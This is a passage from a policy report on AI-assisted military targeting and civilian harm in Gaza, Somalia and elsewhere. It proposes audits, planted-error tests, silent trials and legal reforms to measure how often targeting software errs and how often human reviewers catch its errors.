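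The looser rules alone could therefore explain the rise. But commanders still had to find the additional people they were allowed to strike, and Maven may have helped them do so. Testing this would require knowing how many strikes began with a Maven detection, which the military has not published.

A closer look at 2017 could help show whether Maven started the rise in strikes, because the "before" period includes the months after the rules changed but before Maven arrived. Maven cannot have started the rise if strikes had already increased sharply in those months, but it would be a more likely cause if they increased only in 2018.

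Official casualty figures are of little help. US forces have confirmed only five civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while Airwars estimates 91 to 167. Africa Command tracked 14 allegations in 2018 and judged two credible, according to The Intercept (2019). The Intercept also found signs that the command might count every man of military age killed in a strike as a combatant. If so, its figures would leave out civilian men mistaken for militants, the error that matters most here. Airwars depends on local reports from places that are hard to reach, so some of its cases may be wrong as well. *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command stopped sharing casualty estimates altogether in 2025.

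### The case that AI makes strikes more precise

There are good reasons to think AI could protect civilians. Software can compare a target with recent images, search far more intelligence than a person could, and warn that a building is a school. One of +972 Magazine's sources defended Lavender by saying he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Supporters also argue that a faster army can win sooner, so fewer people die in the war overall.

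Advocates have offered little data on harm. The Israeli military told the Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made the human-led process more accurate, but gave no figures for either claim. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians, also without published numbers.

The available figures mostly concern speed. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts had once produced 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the Gospel system generated 100 a day. That is about 730 times the earlier rate. An army that used even a small part of that capacity could make each strike much safer and still kill more civilians. In Somalia, where strikes rose 2.4 times, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 per cent to keep the total unchanged.

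Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that this happened in Gaza. Israel said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Daniel says that at a cabinet meeting two days into the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets rather than 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

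The exchange suggests that a shortage of targets was limiting the bombing, and AI later helped end that shortage. But Netanyahu reportedly answered, "I don't care about targets", and demanded that the air force bring down buildings. If he would have insisted on heavy bombing anyway, AI may have changed how the army chose and justified its targets more than the number of bombs it dropped. Ben Daniel thinks AI changed both, and made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, lawful decisions. The comparison with 2014 cannot settle this, because Israel's war aims and its limits on civilian deaths had changed along with the software.

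### Which numbers exist

Some of the missing data are secret, while others may never have existed.

| Quantity | Public | Secret or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes that AI supported | Israel's statement that Gospel helped it bomb 12,000 targets by early November 2023; scattered American statements | The number of Maven-aided strikes in Iraq and Syria is classified; for the strike that killed al-Rawi, Central Command could not say |
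| Recommendations made and overridden | No official totals | Unpublished; software logs may contain them |
| Time spent on each review | Accounts by unnamed Israeli officers | No official figures; it is unclear whether anyone calculates them |
| Error rate | Maven's figures from 2024; Lavender's reported 10 per cent | Current rates, if anyone measures them |
| Errors found after a strike | Some reviews of civilian harm | Apparently nobody routinely records whether AI contributed |
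| Civilians harmed | Some official totals and outside counts | Africa Command no longer shares its estimates |

Public records document civilian harm better than they document AI's part in it. In a report required by Congress, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Such admissions give a death toll but not the error rate or catch rate of any software involved.

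Inspectors with security clearance could examine classified figures without publishing them. They could also use old logs to work out how long reviews took and when reviewers overrode the system, if it stored when each recommendation appeared and what the reviewer did. They could learn much less about a strike like the one that killed al-Rawi if nobody recorded whether the target came from an algorithm.

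### What before-and-after comparisons can establish

Recorded deaths in Somalia rose after Maven arrived, so Maven was not enough to make the American campaign safer overall. But the comparison does not show how many people would have died without Maven. Deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52, which is consistent with Maven having either reduced or increased them. Looser rules alone might have raised the rate to 0.78, with Maven then cutting it by a third. Or the rules might have raised it only to 0.45, with Maven adding the rest.

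A comparison with another country would be more informative if the United States had loosened its rules there without introducing Maven. A better study would compare strikes with and without AI support in the same months and under the same rules. It would still have to account for the choice of targets, because commanders might use AI mainly for hidden or moving targets, which are harder to identify with or without AI.

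Researchers would also need data on many strikes. If 20 per cent of strikes without AI harmed civilians and 15 per cent of strikes with AI did, they would need about 900 strikes of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The Somalia study covers 217 in total. The campaign in Iran, with more than 13,000 targets, was large enough, but the comparison would also require records of which targets AI had helped to select and an investigation of the harm from each strike.

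## How to measure the risk before use expands

While a system is still in limited use, an army could collect most of the figures that are missing for Gaza, Somalia and Iran. It would need several methods, because measuring how often the software is wrong reveals little about how often reviewers notice its errors.

### Tests in operational conditions

Testers can park 50 missile launchers and 50 water tankers on a range, cover some of them with nets or smoke, and run the software on images of the scene. They know what each vehicle is, so they can count omission errors as well as wrong labels and calculate a separate error rate for each condition. Commanders need these separate rates to follow CSET's advice that they set the time, place and context in which their staff may use a system.

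These tests tie up vehicles, aircraft and people, and still give only rough estimates. If the software mislabels 2 of 20 tankers in smoke, its true error rate in those conditions could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 per cent.

Tests will overstate a system's performance if testers choose conditions that suit it. Auditors criticised the Navy's tests of Aegis in the 1980s as unrealistic. One safeguard is to have a separate team try to fool the software. That team's results should not be combined with the ordinary error rate, because they show how badly the system can perform against a clever opponent rather than how it usually performs.

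### Silent running

In silent running, the software receives live data and stores its recommendations, but the staff don't see them. Researchers later compare the recommendations with what turned out to be true. Hospitals use this method to test medical AI before it affects patients.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe their Toronto model, which used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. In earlier tests, it scored 0.90 on a measure where 1 means perfect separation of the two groups and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On live data from 523 kidneys, it scored 0.50 and flagged every kidney as obstructed.

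The researchers noticed that the new patients were younger, but adjusting for age and for the side of the body barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The model had been trained on JPEG images, and the new ones were PNG files. Converting them raised the score to 0.85, and a retrained model scored 0.91 on another 711 kidneys. A targeting model might fail in the same way if a satellite company changed how it processes its images, and a test on archived images would not reveal the problem.

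Silent running is safe because nobody acts on a wrong recommendation. It also prevents the software from influencing the decisions researchers compare it with, which would distort the evidence. The main drawback is delay. The Toronto team's first trial took about five months, and a commander at war may not want to wait that long for a tool that seems to work.

The method gives no information about how reviewers use the advice, because they never see it. It can also measure agreement with human judgement instead of accuracy. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually needed an operation, which depended partly on the surgeons' judgement. An army that compared its software's output with its analysts' target lists would have a worse problem, because both could repeat the same outdated record, like the one for the school in Minab.

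The label "silent trial" does not guarantee quality. A global review found that hospitals differ greatly in how they conduct these trials and what they measure, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends testing a locked model, meaning one that nobody changes during the trial. If developers update the software halfway through, the results describe a mixture of two systems.

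### Audits of a random sample

An audit estimates the error rate in actual use. Auditors draw recommendations at random and check each one against evidence that the software did not use, such as recent images from another source or a directory of local schools. The sample should include recommendations that reviewers rejected and those that led to no strike. The selection has to be random because staff otherwise tend to investigate the cases that looked doubtful or ended badly.

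If each case takes two hours, an audit of 400 recommendations takes 800 hours, or about a month's work for five people. That is little work compared with an air campaign, but it requires experienced analysts whom the headquarters wants for other work.

Auditors can repeat the software's mistakes if they use the same sources, as may have happened when Israeli staff checked Lavender. They are also prone to automation bias, so they should reach their own conclusion before they see the software's answer.

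Measuring omission errors requires a separate sample of unflagged images, which must be large when targets are rare. If one unflagged image in 1,000 contains a launcher, analysts would have to examine 10,000 images to find about ten.

### Planted errors

An army can measure the catch rate by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many the reviewers stop. Airports use a similar test called threat image projection, in which a computer adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system shows that the item was fictional, and the screener examines the bag again without it. Otherwise the system records a miss.

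Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who spotted more of the projected images also found more of the real items that testers tried to smuggle through, so the scores measure a relevant skill. But the scores overstated how well screeners detected real items. Screeners found 79 per cent of the real items and a larger share of the projected ones.

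One reason may be that some projected images look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from an airport where the average catch rate was 88 per cent. By their ratings, 34 per cent of such images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Military reviewers would also score too well if the photographs of planted targets were slightly sharper than those of real ones.

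Someone from outside the headquarters should choose the planted errors and decide when they appear, because staff may find out about a test in advance if their colleagues run it. GAO reports that screeners at 40 American airports did worse on covert tests run by an outside contractor than on those run by local staff. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and some airports had struggled to find testers whom the screeners would not recognise.

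A high catch rate can also result from rejecting too much. A screener who stopped every bag would catch every projected gun. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. An army can avoid this problem by planting recommendations it knows to be correct alongside the wrong ones and counting how many of each the reviewers reject.

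The main drawback of planting errors is the number of reviews required. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, about 2.9 per cent of bags contained a projected item. At that rate, 100 planted errors require about 3,400 reviews. Planting them more densely would save time, but it would weaken the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets, and so make the measured catch rate too high.

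An army also cannot rely on a catch rate measured in another field. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings supposedly suggested by a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Both groups did far worse than airport screeners do with projected guns, though all were professionals.

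### Records of overrides and review time

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. It is a tempting measure of safety because software can easily record every acceptance and rejection. In an invented example, two headquarters have the same override rate.

| | Headquarters A | Headquarters B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 1,000 |
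| Wrong recommendations rejected | 95 | 90 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 5 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Uncaught errors | 5 | 910 |

Headquarters A has a good system and attentive reviewers. Headquarters B has a poor system, and its reviewers catch only 9 per cent of the errors. A commander who saw only the override rate could not tell them apart. The commander could easily distinguish them with an audit of 400 accepted recommendations, which would probably find no errors at A and about 37 at B.

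Changes in the override rate are more useful than its level. If the rate halves in the week after an update, the software may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking its decisions. Either way, the headquarters has a reason to audit.

Short review times can also be a warning sign. If each image takes five seconds to load, a reviewer who decides in four seconds cannot have compared two of them. A log of which images the reviewer opened is more useful, because it shows whether she called up the evidence at all. War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* recommends monitoring the performance of operators as well as that of the AI, much as air forces continuously evaluate their crews.

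The time a case stays open on a reviewer's screen does not prove that the reviewer read it. Once reviewers learn that their commander monitors these times, some will leave each case open for a minute to appear careful, then approve it without reading it.

### Reports of near misses

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System was created partly because a warning did not reach other airlines. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* reports that a United Airlines crew had an incident in October 1974 that the company discussed only internally. The incident foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 near Washington that December. All 92 people on board died, according to Hooey (2021) in *Aviation Safety Reporting System*.

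The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to use reports against their senders. Pilots and others in aviation were still uneasy about reporting to the agency that could punish them, so the FAA asked NASA to take over, according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. NASA removes the names from reports and destroys the originals. Someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, though this does not cover crimes or accidents.

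By the end of 2023, NASA had received more than two million reports and sent 7,436 safety alerts. Some alerts concerned ordinary problems, such as a marking at Los Angeles airport that pilots could misread in bad weather. The airport agreed to repaint and move it after the alert.

Such reports show how errors happen, but they are a poor measure of how often. The number of reports fell by 39 per cent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the fall does not mean that flying became 39 per cent safer. The public database is even less suitable for calculating rates, because it contains under 20 per cent of the reports, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA also surveyed pilots directly, but *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that reviewers concluded nobody should use the results to measure rates or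 trends in safety.

A military version of aviation's reporting system could have spread the lessons of the false report about the Chinese ship to every headquarters that uses similar tools. CSET suggests that each unit appoint a responsible AI officer to record the system's flaws and its users' mistakes. That would be quick to set up, but aviation's experience suggests that people may not report their mistakes to an officer in their own chain of command. An analyst who admits that she nearly approved a clinic as a target needs to know that the report will not end her career. An independent office with security clearance would probably receive more reports.

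### Setting a limit before expanding

The error rate from an audit and the catch rate from planted errors are enough to estimate how many errors reviewers will miss. Suppose an audit of 400 recommendations finds 8 wrong, and reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors. The best estimates are then an error rate of 2 per cent and a catch rate of 70 per cent. Over the next 10,000 decisions, the software would make about 200 errors, and reviewers would miss about 60 of them.

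Both samples are small, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 3.9 per cent, and the true catch rate from 60 to 78 per cent. The favourable ends of these ranges give about 20 uncaught errors, and the unfavourable ends give about 150.

Both rates are unlikely to be at the worst ends of their ranges, and a calculation that allows for this gives a range of roughly 30 to 125. The more pessimistic range is still a reasonable basis for decisions that can kill people. It accounts only for sampling error, not for flaws such as unrealistic planted errors or auditors who rely on the same sources as the software.

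Suppose commanders had decided in advance to accept no more than 100 uncaught errors in the next stage. The best estimate of 60 is below this limit, but the upper figure of about 150 is not, so they should not yet expand to 10,000 decisions. They could approve a smaller stage of about 6,400 decisions, for which the upper figure is just under 100, or they could collect more evidence. The table shows what more evidence would achieve if the larger samples contained the same shares of errors and catches.

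| Recommendations audited | Errors planted | Best estimate of uncaught errors in 10,000 decisions | Upper figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 60 | 154 |
| 400 | 400 | 60 | 135 |
| 1,600 | 100 | 60 | 111 |
| 1,600 | 400 | 60 | 97 |

Enlarging the audit helps more than planting more errors, because the eight errors in the first audit are too few to estimate a rate reliably. Only the last row meets the limit.

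Each kind of error needs its own limit, and no formula can supply it. An army might tolerate a hundred mislabelled lorries in a supply report, but not a hundred strikes on the wrong buildings. For the gravest errors, the limit may be so low that, by the rule of three, no practical audit could show that the system meets it. The army would then have to keep a slower, independent check for decisions that could lead to such errors. It should also measure, in the same way, how well staff perform without the software, since they may do worse.

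The calculation assumes that the next stage will resemble the test. Reviewers who catch 70 per cent of errors when they see 200 recommendations a day may catch far fewer when they see 1,000. The exercise should therefore run at the pace planned for the next stage, and the headquarters should repeat the measurements after a major update or a move to a new theatre.

War on the Rocks also recommends introducing military AI in phases, starting in training, so that people can learn how the technology fails while there is still time to correct it. It gives the example of a US Air Force electronic warfare wing that plans to use machine learning first to speed up the reprogramming of aircraft software, which can take several years, before moving on to systems that adjust to threats almost instantly.

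A limit is useful only if exceeding it has consequences. Defense Daily reported that American officials who test airport security had submitted nine weaknesses to a formal repair process since 2015, and that the process had resolved none of them by September 2018. The written limit for a military system should name the person who must stop the expansion and describe how the staff will work while it is stopped.

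### Remedies for over-reliance

An army can also lower the upper figure by helping reviewers catch more errors, but attempts to improve people's reliance on AI have had mixed results. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counted seven positive effects, five negative ones and six cases with no clear effect.

#### Judging before seeing the advice

One of the better-supported remedies for automation bias is asking people to commit to an answer before they see the software's recommendation. In experiments with single decisions, this and other ways of interrupting automatic acceptance reduced the bias more reliably than explanations did, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). But three such interventions failed in a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Answering first did not protect Holbrook's participants either.

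*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the interventions that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones that users found frustrating or cumbersome. These designs also take time, but a headquarters could limit the delay by hiding the recommendation in only a random 5 per cent of cases. The analysts' answers in those cases would also show how often they disagree with the software when it has not influenced them.

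#### Showing confidence

Software can display a confidence level with each recommendation. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the AI's confidence level followed its recommendations more when they were right and less when they were wrong. This is the ideal result, because an intervention that only makes people more sceptical also makes them reject good advice.

The remedy depends on the confidence figures being accurate. If the software is right in only 60 per cent of the cases it marks as 90 per cent certain, the display will encourage people to trust the software too much. A model trained without examples of a particular kind of decoy may give a wrong answer with high confidence. An audit should therefore check the confidence figures as well as the recommendations.

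#### Practice with failures

Planted errors can improve performance as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students searched for a letter that appeared in 10 per cent of displays. Extra displays that contained the letter, followed by feedback, helped them find it more often in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent, and the students took about 8 per cent longer to decide that the letter was absent.

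The side effects were small, but the benefit was narrow. When students looked for two letters, they improved mainly on the one that the researchers planted more often. Reviewers who practise on mislabelled tankers may therefore get better at spotting tankers without becoming more likely to notice a school. The students also seemed to improve because targets appeared more common, so the benefit may fade when the planting stops.

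There is less evidence for training courses that let people watch the software fail. In Skitka's experiment, a lesson on automation bias reduced only commission errors, but seeing real failures might work better than hearing about them. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners were shown projected threats with immediate feedback and caught more of them over four years, but the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the stored images.

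#### Rotating reviewers

Evidence that attention fades supports the use of short shifts. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) cites a study in which airport screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study changed position about every 20 minutes. Neither study shows how many more errors an army would catch by rotating its analysts. Rotation also adds handovers, and a gap between two controllers contributed to the loss of the Black Hawks over Iraq.

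#### The cost of rejecting good advice

Any of these remedies could make reviewers reject more recommendations, both wrong and correct. Suppose one raises the catch rate from 70 to 85 per cent, but also raises the share of correct recommendations that reviewers reject from 1 to 3 per cent. Over 10,000 decisions with 200 errors, reviewers would stop 30 more errors and reject 196 more correct recommendations.

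This is an excellent trade if rejection means a second analyst looks at the target an hour later, but it may be a terrible one if the recommendations are warnings of incoming missiles. Experiments should therefore report both effects. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does this with a single measure that covers over-reliance and under-reliance. It tests a design that shows users reasons for the AI's advice when their trust is low and reasons against it when their trust is high.

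### What war makes harder

#### Uncertain truth

Auditors in a war will often be unable to determine what was in a building. Suppose they find 8 errors among 400 recommendations but cannot resolve another 20. Excluding those cases gives an error rate of about 2 per cent. If all 20 were wrong, the rate would be 7 per cent, and the expected number of uncaught errors in 10,000 decisions would rise from 60 to 210.

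The true error rate probably lies between the lower and upper figures, but unresolved cases are likely to be harder than average for the software too. The audit should report these cases separately and count them as errors in the upper figure. Counting them as errors would also give the army a reason to collect better evidence, because the upper figure would fall each time it showed that the software had been right.

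#### Enemies who adapt

An enemy who discovers a weakness in a model may exploit it within days, whereas the bags passing through an airport change slowly. A single audit before use expands offers little protection against this, and small, frequent audits would do better. Suppose auditors check 50 random recommendations every week and investigate whenever they find four or more errors. If the true error rate stays at 2 per cent, they will have a false alarm about once a year. If a new decoy raises the rate to 10 per cent, they will have a 75 per cent chance of noticing each week.

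At 1,000 decisions a day, a system makes 7,000 in a week, so a headquarters that suspects a new deception should restrict the system's use before the audit confirms it. Auditors also need evidence from a source that the decoy does not fool, such as a different type of sensor.

#### Secrecy

An army has good reason to hide its error rates, since they could show an enemy which kind of camouflage works. Airport security has partly solved the same problem. GAO's public report on American screeners leaves out their scores, but it discloses that up to 14 per cent of airports sent in no data in one year on the threat images projected to test screeners. One reason was that officials had switched the projections off on some new machines for an extended period because of software problems.

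A defence ministry could publish how many recommendations it audited, when it last planted errors and whether the results were within the limit, while keeping the rates secret. Outsiders would then know whether the ministry had measured the risk, though they would still have to trust the people who did the measuring.

#### Planted errors that someone acts on

Planting a false target in a live military system to test reviewers could lead to the kind of strike that the test is meant to prevent. The target has real coordinates, where people may live, and reviewers may miss the error. When an airport screener misses a projected gun, no passenger is in danger, because the gun does not exist.

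The army could add a block that stops planted targets from reaching a weapon, but the block could fail. Suppose a command plants 1,000 false targets a year, reviewers miss 30 per cent of them, and the block fails once in every 1,000 uses. The test would then cause a wrongful attack about once every three years. Planted targets therefore belong in exercises, on a system with no connection to weapons.

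The drawback of that restriction is that reviewers in an exercise know nobody will die and may expect tricks, so they could be less careful or more suspicious than usual. One compromise is to mix old, closed cases into the work of analysts who label images, several steps before anyone selects a target. The old cases are then removed automatically before the next step. Even then, the analysts must know that an odd-looking case may be real. Buser and colleagues mention a related danger at airports, where screeners may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projected item.

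## Which rules require measurement and where they fall short

No published American rule appears to require commanders to find out how often targeting software is wrong, or how often the people reviewing its output catch the errors, before they rely on it. The strictest testing rules cover weapons that choose their own targets. Rules that also cover software that only recommends targets are mostly voluntary or vague.

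### Directive 3000.09 and its gap

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last updated it in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive requires developers of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to verify its software and test it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who takes countermeasures. They must test it again if it later changes, for instance through machine learning.

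Senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and before fielding. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised ones that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected, need the tests but not the senior reviews.

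Suppose a drone and a targeting program use the same vision model to recognise missile launchers. If the drone attacks launchers without further human action, its makers must run the tests and normally obtain both approvals. If the program only puts launchers at the top of a list, the directive requires neither the tests nor the approvals, even if the officer who receives the list has ten seconds for each entry. This difference is based on the presumption that the officer still makes the decision. But Rosen and Anderson-Samways write for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that such software can merge several steps of analysis into one recommendation, and that people under time pressure then verify less.

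Other Pentagon rules on buying software can still require tests, and Maven's new status as a programme of record should bring more tests. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 also provides for a framework to assess AI models, which the Institute for Law & AI counts among the act's most important AI provisions. But the Pentagon had not finished the framework when Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote, and they wanted more money for testing in the meantime.

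No 2026 revision of the directive appears to be public. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive is only department policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing a person without real human control. The Pentagon could therefore relax many of its safeguards without a vote in Congress.

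Extending the directive to decision support would help, but its tests mainly show whether a weapon works as intended. Testing the software alone cannot measure the catch rate, which also depends on the reviewers and how many targets they must handle in an hour.

### The duty to take precautions

The law of war applies to every attack, whatever software the attacker uses. Attackers must take all feasible precautions to verify that a target is military and to limit foreseeable harm to civilians. They must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* cites both duties as customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined.

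"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, so nobody can derive a minimum review time from it. An hour's check may be feasible for a building that has stood for 30 years but not for a launcher that is about to drive away. An army creates some of these circumstances itself. If a headquarters gives two analysts 1,000 targets a day, they cannot spend ten minutes on each, but that limit results from the headquarters' own staffing decision. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence in the case of the school in Minab. If those reports are right, it would be hard to argue that nothing more was feasible.

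The duty applies to each attack and does not require anyone to calculate an error rate across many attacks. Yet the error rate affects what a reasonable commander would do. A commander who knows that the software mislabels one vehicle in five in smoke has a strong reason to ask for a second source, but if nobody has measured this, she can honestly believe that a glance is enough. Because the law judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them, a lack of measurement may make a careless decision easier to defend.

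Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions comes closer to requiring tests in advance. It obliges member states to review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, although the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy.

Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether Article 36 covers software that only recommends. A targeting program injures nobody by itself, and a broad reading might force lawyers to review every digital map. But a program that decides which 1,000 sites a commander sees seems to be part of an army's method of fighting. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to settle the matter by requiring reviews of such software. Reviewers would still be judging whether the law prohibits some use of the software, not how often it errs. They would need test results to do this well, but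 they might approve a system with a high error rate if its instructions required users to verify everything.

### International texts on automation bias

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers decision support as well as weapons. Under provision G, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand what it can and cannot do, so that they make judgements suited to the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Another provision calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life.

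More than 50 countries have endorsed the declaration, but it is not legally binding. A state could also follow provision G by giving its officers a course without checking whether they catch more errors afterwards. This is a serious weakness because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias.

The United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has included similar language in its drafts, which call on states to reduce automation bias among operators but do not set an acceptable level of bias or prescribe a way to measure it. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not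 decided whether it will be binding.

Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might leave out software like Maven. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the rule on weapons reviews, had urged states before the conference to address AI-led targeting too. It argues that such systems have so far led to more attacks with little human evaluation. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that existing treaties and principles do not distinguish modern AI from older autonomous weapons. Engineers can predict how a conventional air-defence program will respond to a given radar track, but a learned model may unexpectedly misclassify an unfamiliar target, so it needs more varied tests.

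### The offices that would do the measuring

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic tests of major systems and reports to Congress. In a May 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, roughly half its previous size. He considered some of its work redundant and said the change would speed up weapons delivery.

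The office checks test plans and results from organisations with an interest in fielding the system. With half the staff, it must examine fewer programmes or examine each less closely, unless much of the earlier work really was redundant. The cut does not prove that testing itself has become worse, since the armed services run most tests themselves.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm have also lost resources. In 2022 Hegseth's predecessor, Lloyd Austin, approved a plan to reduce civilian casualties, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. The current administration has tried to close the centre that develops training and doctrine for this work, but cannot do so without Congress. Just Security writes that resources for the wider effort have "drastically diminished" since early 2025, although the policies formally remain in force.

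These specialists help determine whether a strike killed civilians, so having fewer of them could make a targeting system look safer. Suppose a system causes 100 wrongful strikes and investigators discover ten. If staff cuts halve the share they discover, the official record will show five, and the system will appear to have improved even though it causes just as much harm.

The Pentagon has set deadlines for adopting AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which Hegseth signed in January 2026, directs officials to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release and to hold the first demonstrations of its leading projects by July 2026. It also lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles to rapid fielding. It sets up a board that can waive requirements that are not in statute, and Directive 3000.09 is not a statute.

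A 30-day deadline does not necessarily rule out measurement, since five people could audit 400 recommendations in about a month. But the auditors would need the model from the first day, and engineers would have to connect it to military data in the same month. The next release might arrive before the auditors had finished. The deadline is realistic for a chatbot that drafts memos, but it leaves very little time to find out how a model behaves in a targeting system.

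### Bills before Congress

Senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Just Security compares the bills, several of which would produce some of the missing data.

| Bill | Sponsors | Evidence it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons, Reed | Tests throughout a system's life |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | Tests with a realistic civilian presence, studies of how people and software interact, a store of incident reports |
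| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | A comparison with human error rates, if the Pentagon wants to waive the ban on lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Audit records for high-consequence uses |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Records of targeting decisions |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly, Cotton | A study of how AI affects operators' performance and skills |

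None of the bills would explicitly require a catch rate. Adam Schiff's proposed studies of how people and software interact could include one, and the study that Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton propose might show whether the rate falls as skills fade. Just Security notes that few of the bills require reports of over-reliance or civilian harm, and that none deals with the pace of AI-assisted campaigns. A repository of technical failures might therefore omit a case in which the software accurately repeated an old database entry and three people approved it.

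The Senate Armed Services Committee included many of these ideas in the draft annual defence bill it completed on 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Section 1647, which covers both autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting, would require realistic tests, reviews before fielding, training in how to question and override a system, and a repository of failures. The draft also adopts Elissa Slotkin's ban on lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement, but omits the waiver. Omitting it makes the ban stricter but also seems to remove the only requirement in the six bills to compare a system's error rate with a person's.

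The House version would close much of the gap in Directive 3000.09's scope by making the Pentagon extend it to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". But the Pentagon would write the new policy, and could satisfy a general demand for testing without publishing or even calculating an error rate. An earlier subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee placed the update directly after a section on the rapid deployment of AI models, so the same lawmakers wanted both faster deployment and more control.

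A separate bill in the U.S. Congress, S. 4682, would require human judgement for any military "artificial intelligence capability", a term broad enough to include a targeting program. The bill would not specify how many seconds a reviewer needs to exercise that judgement.

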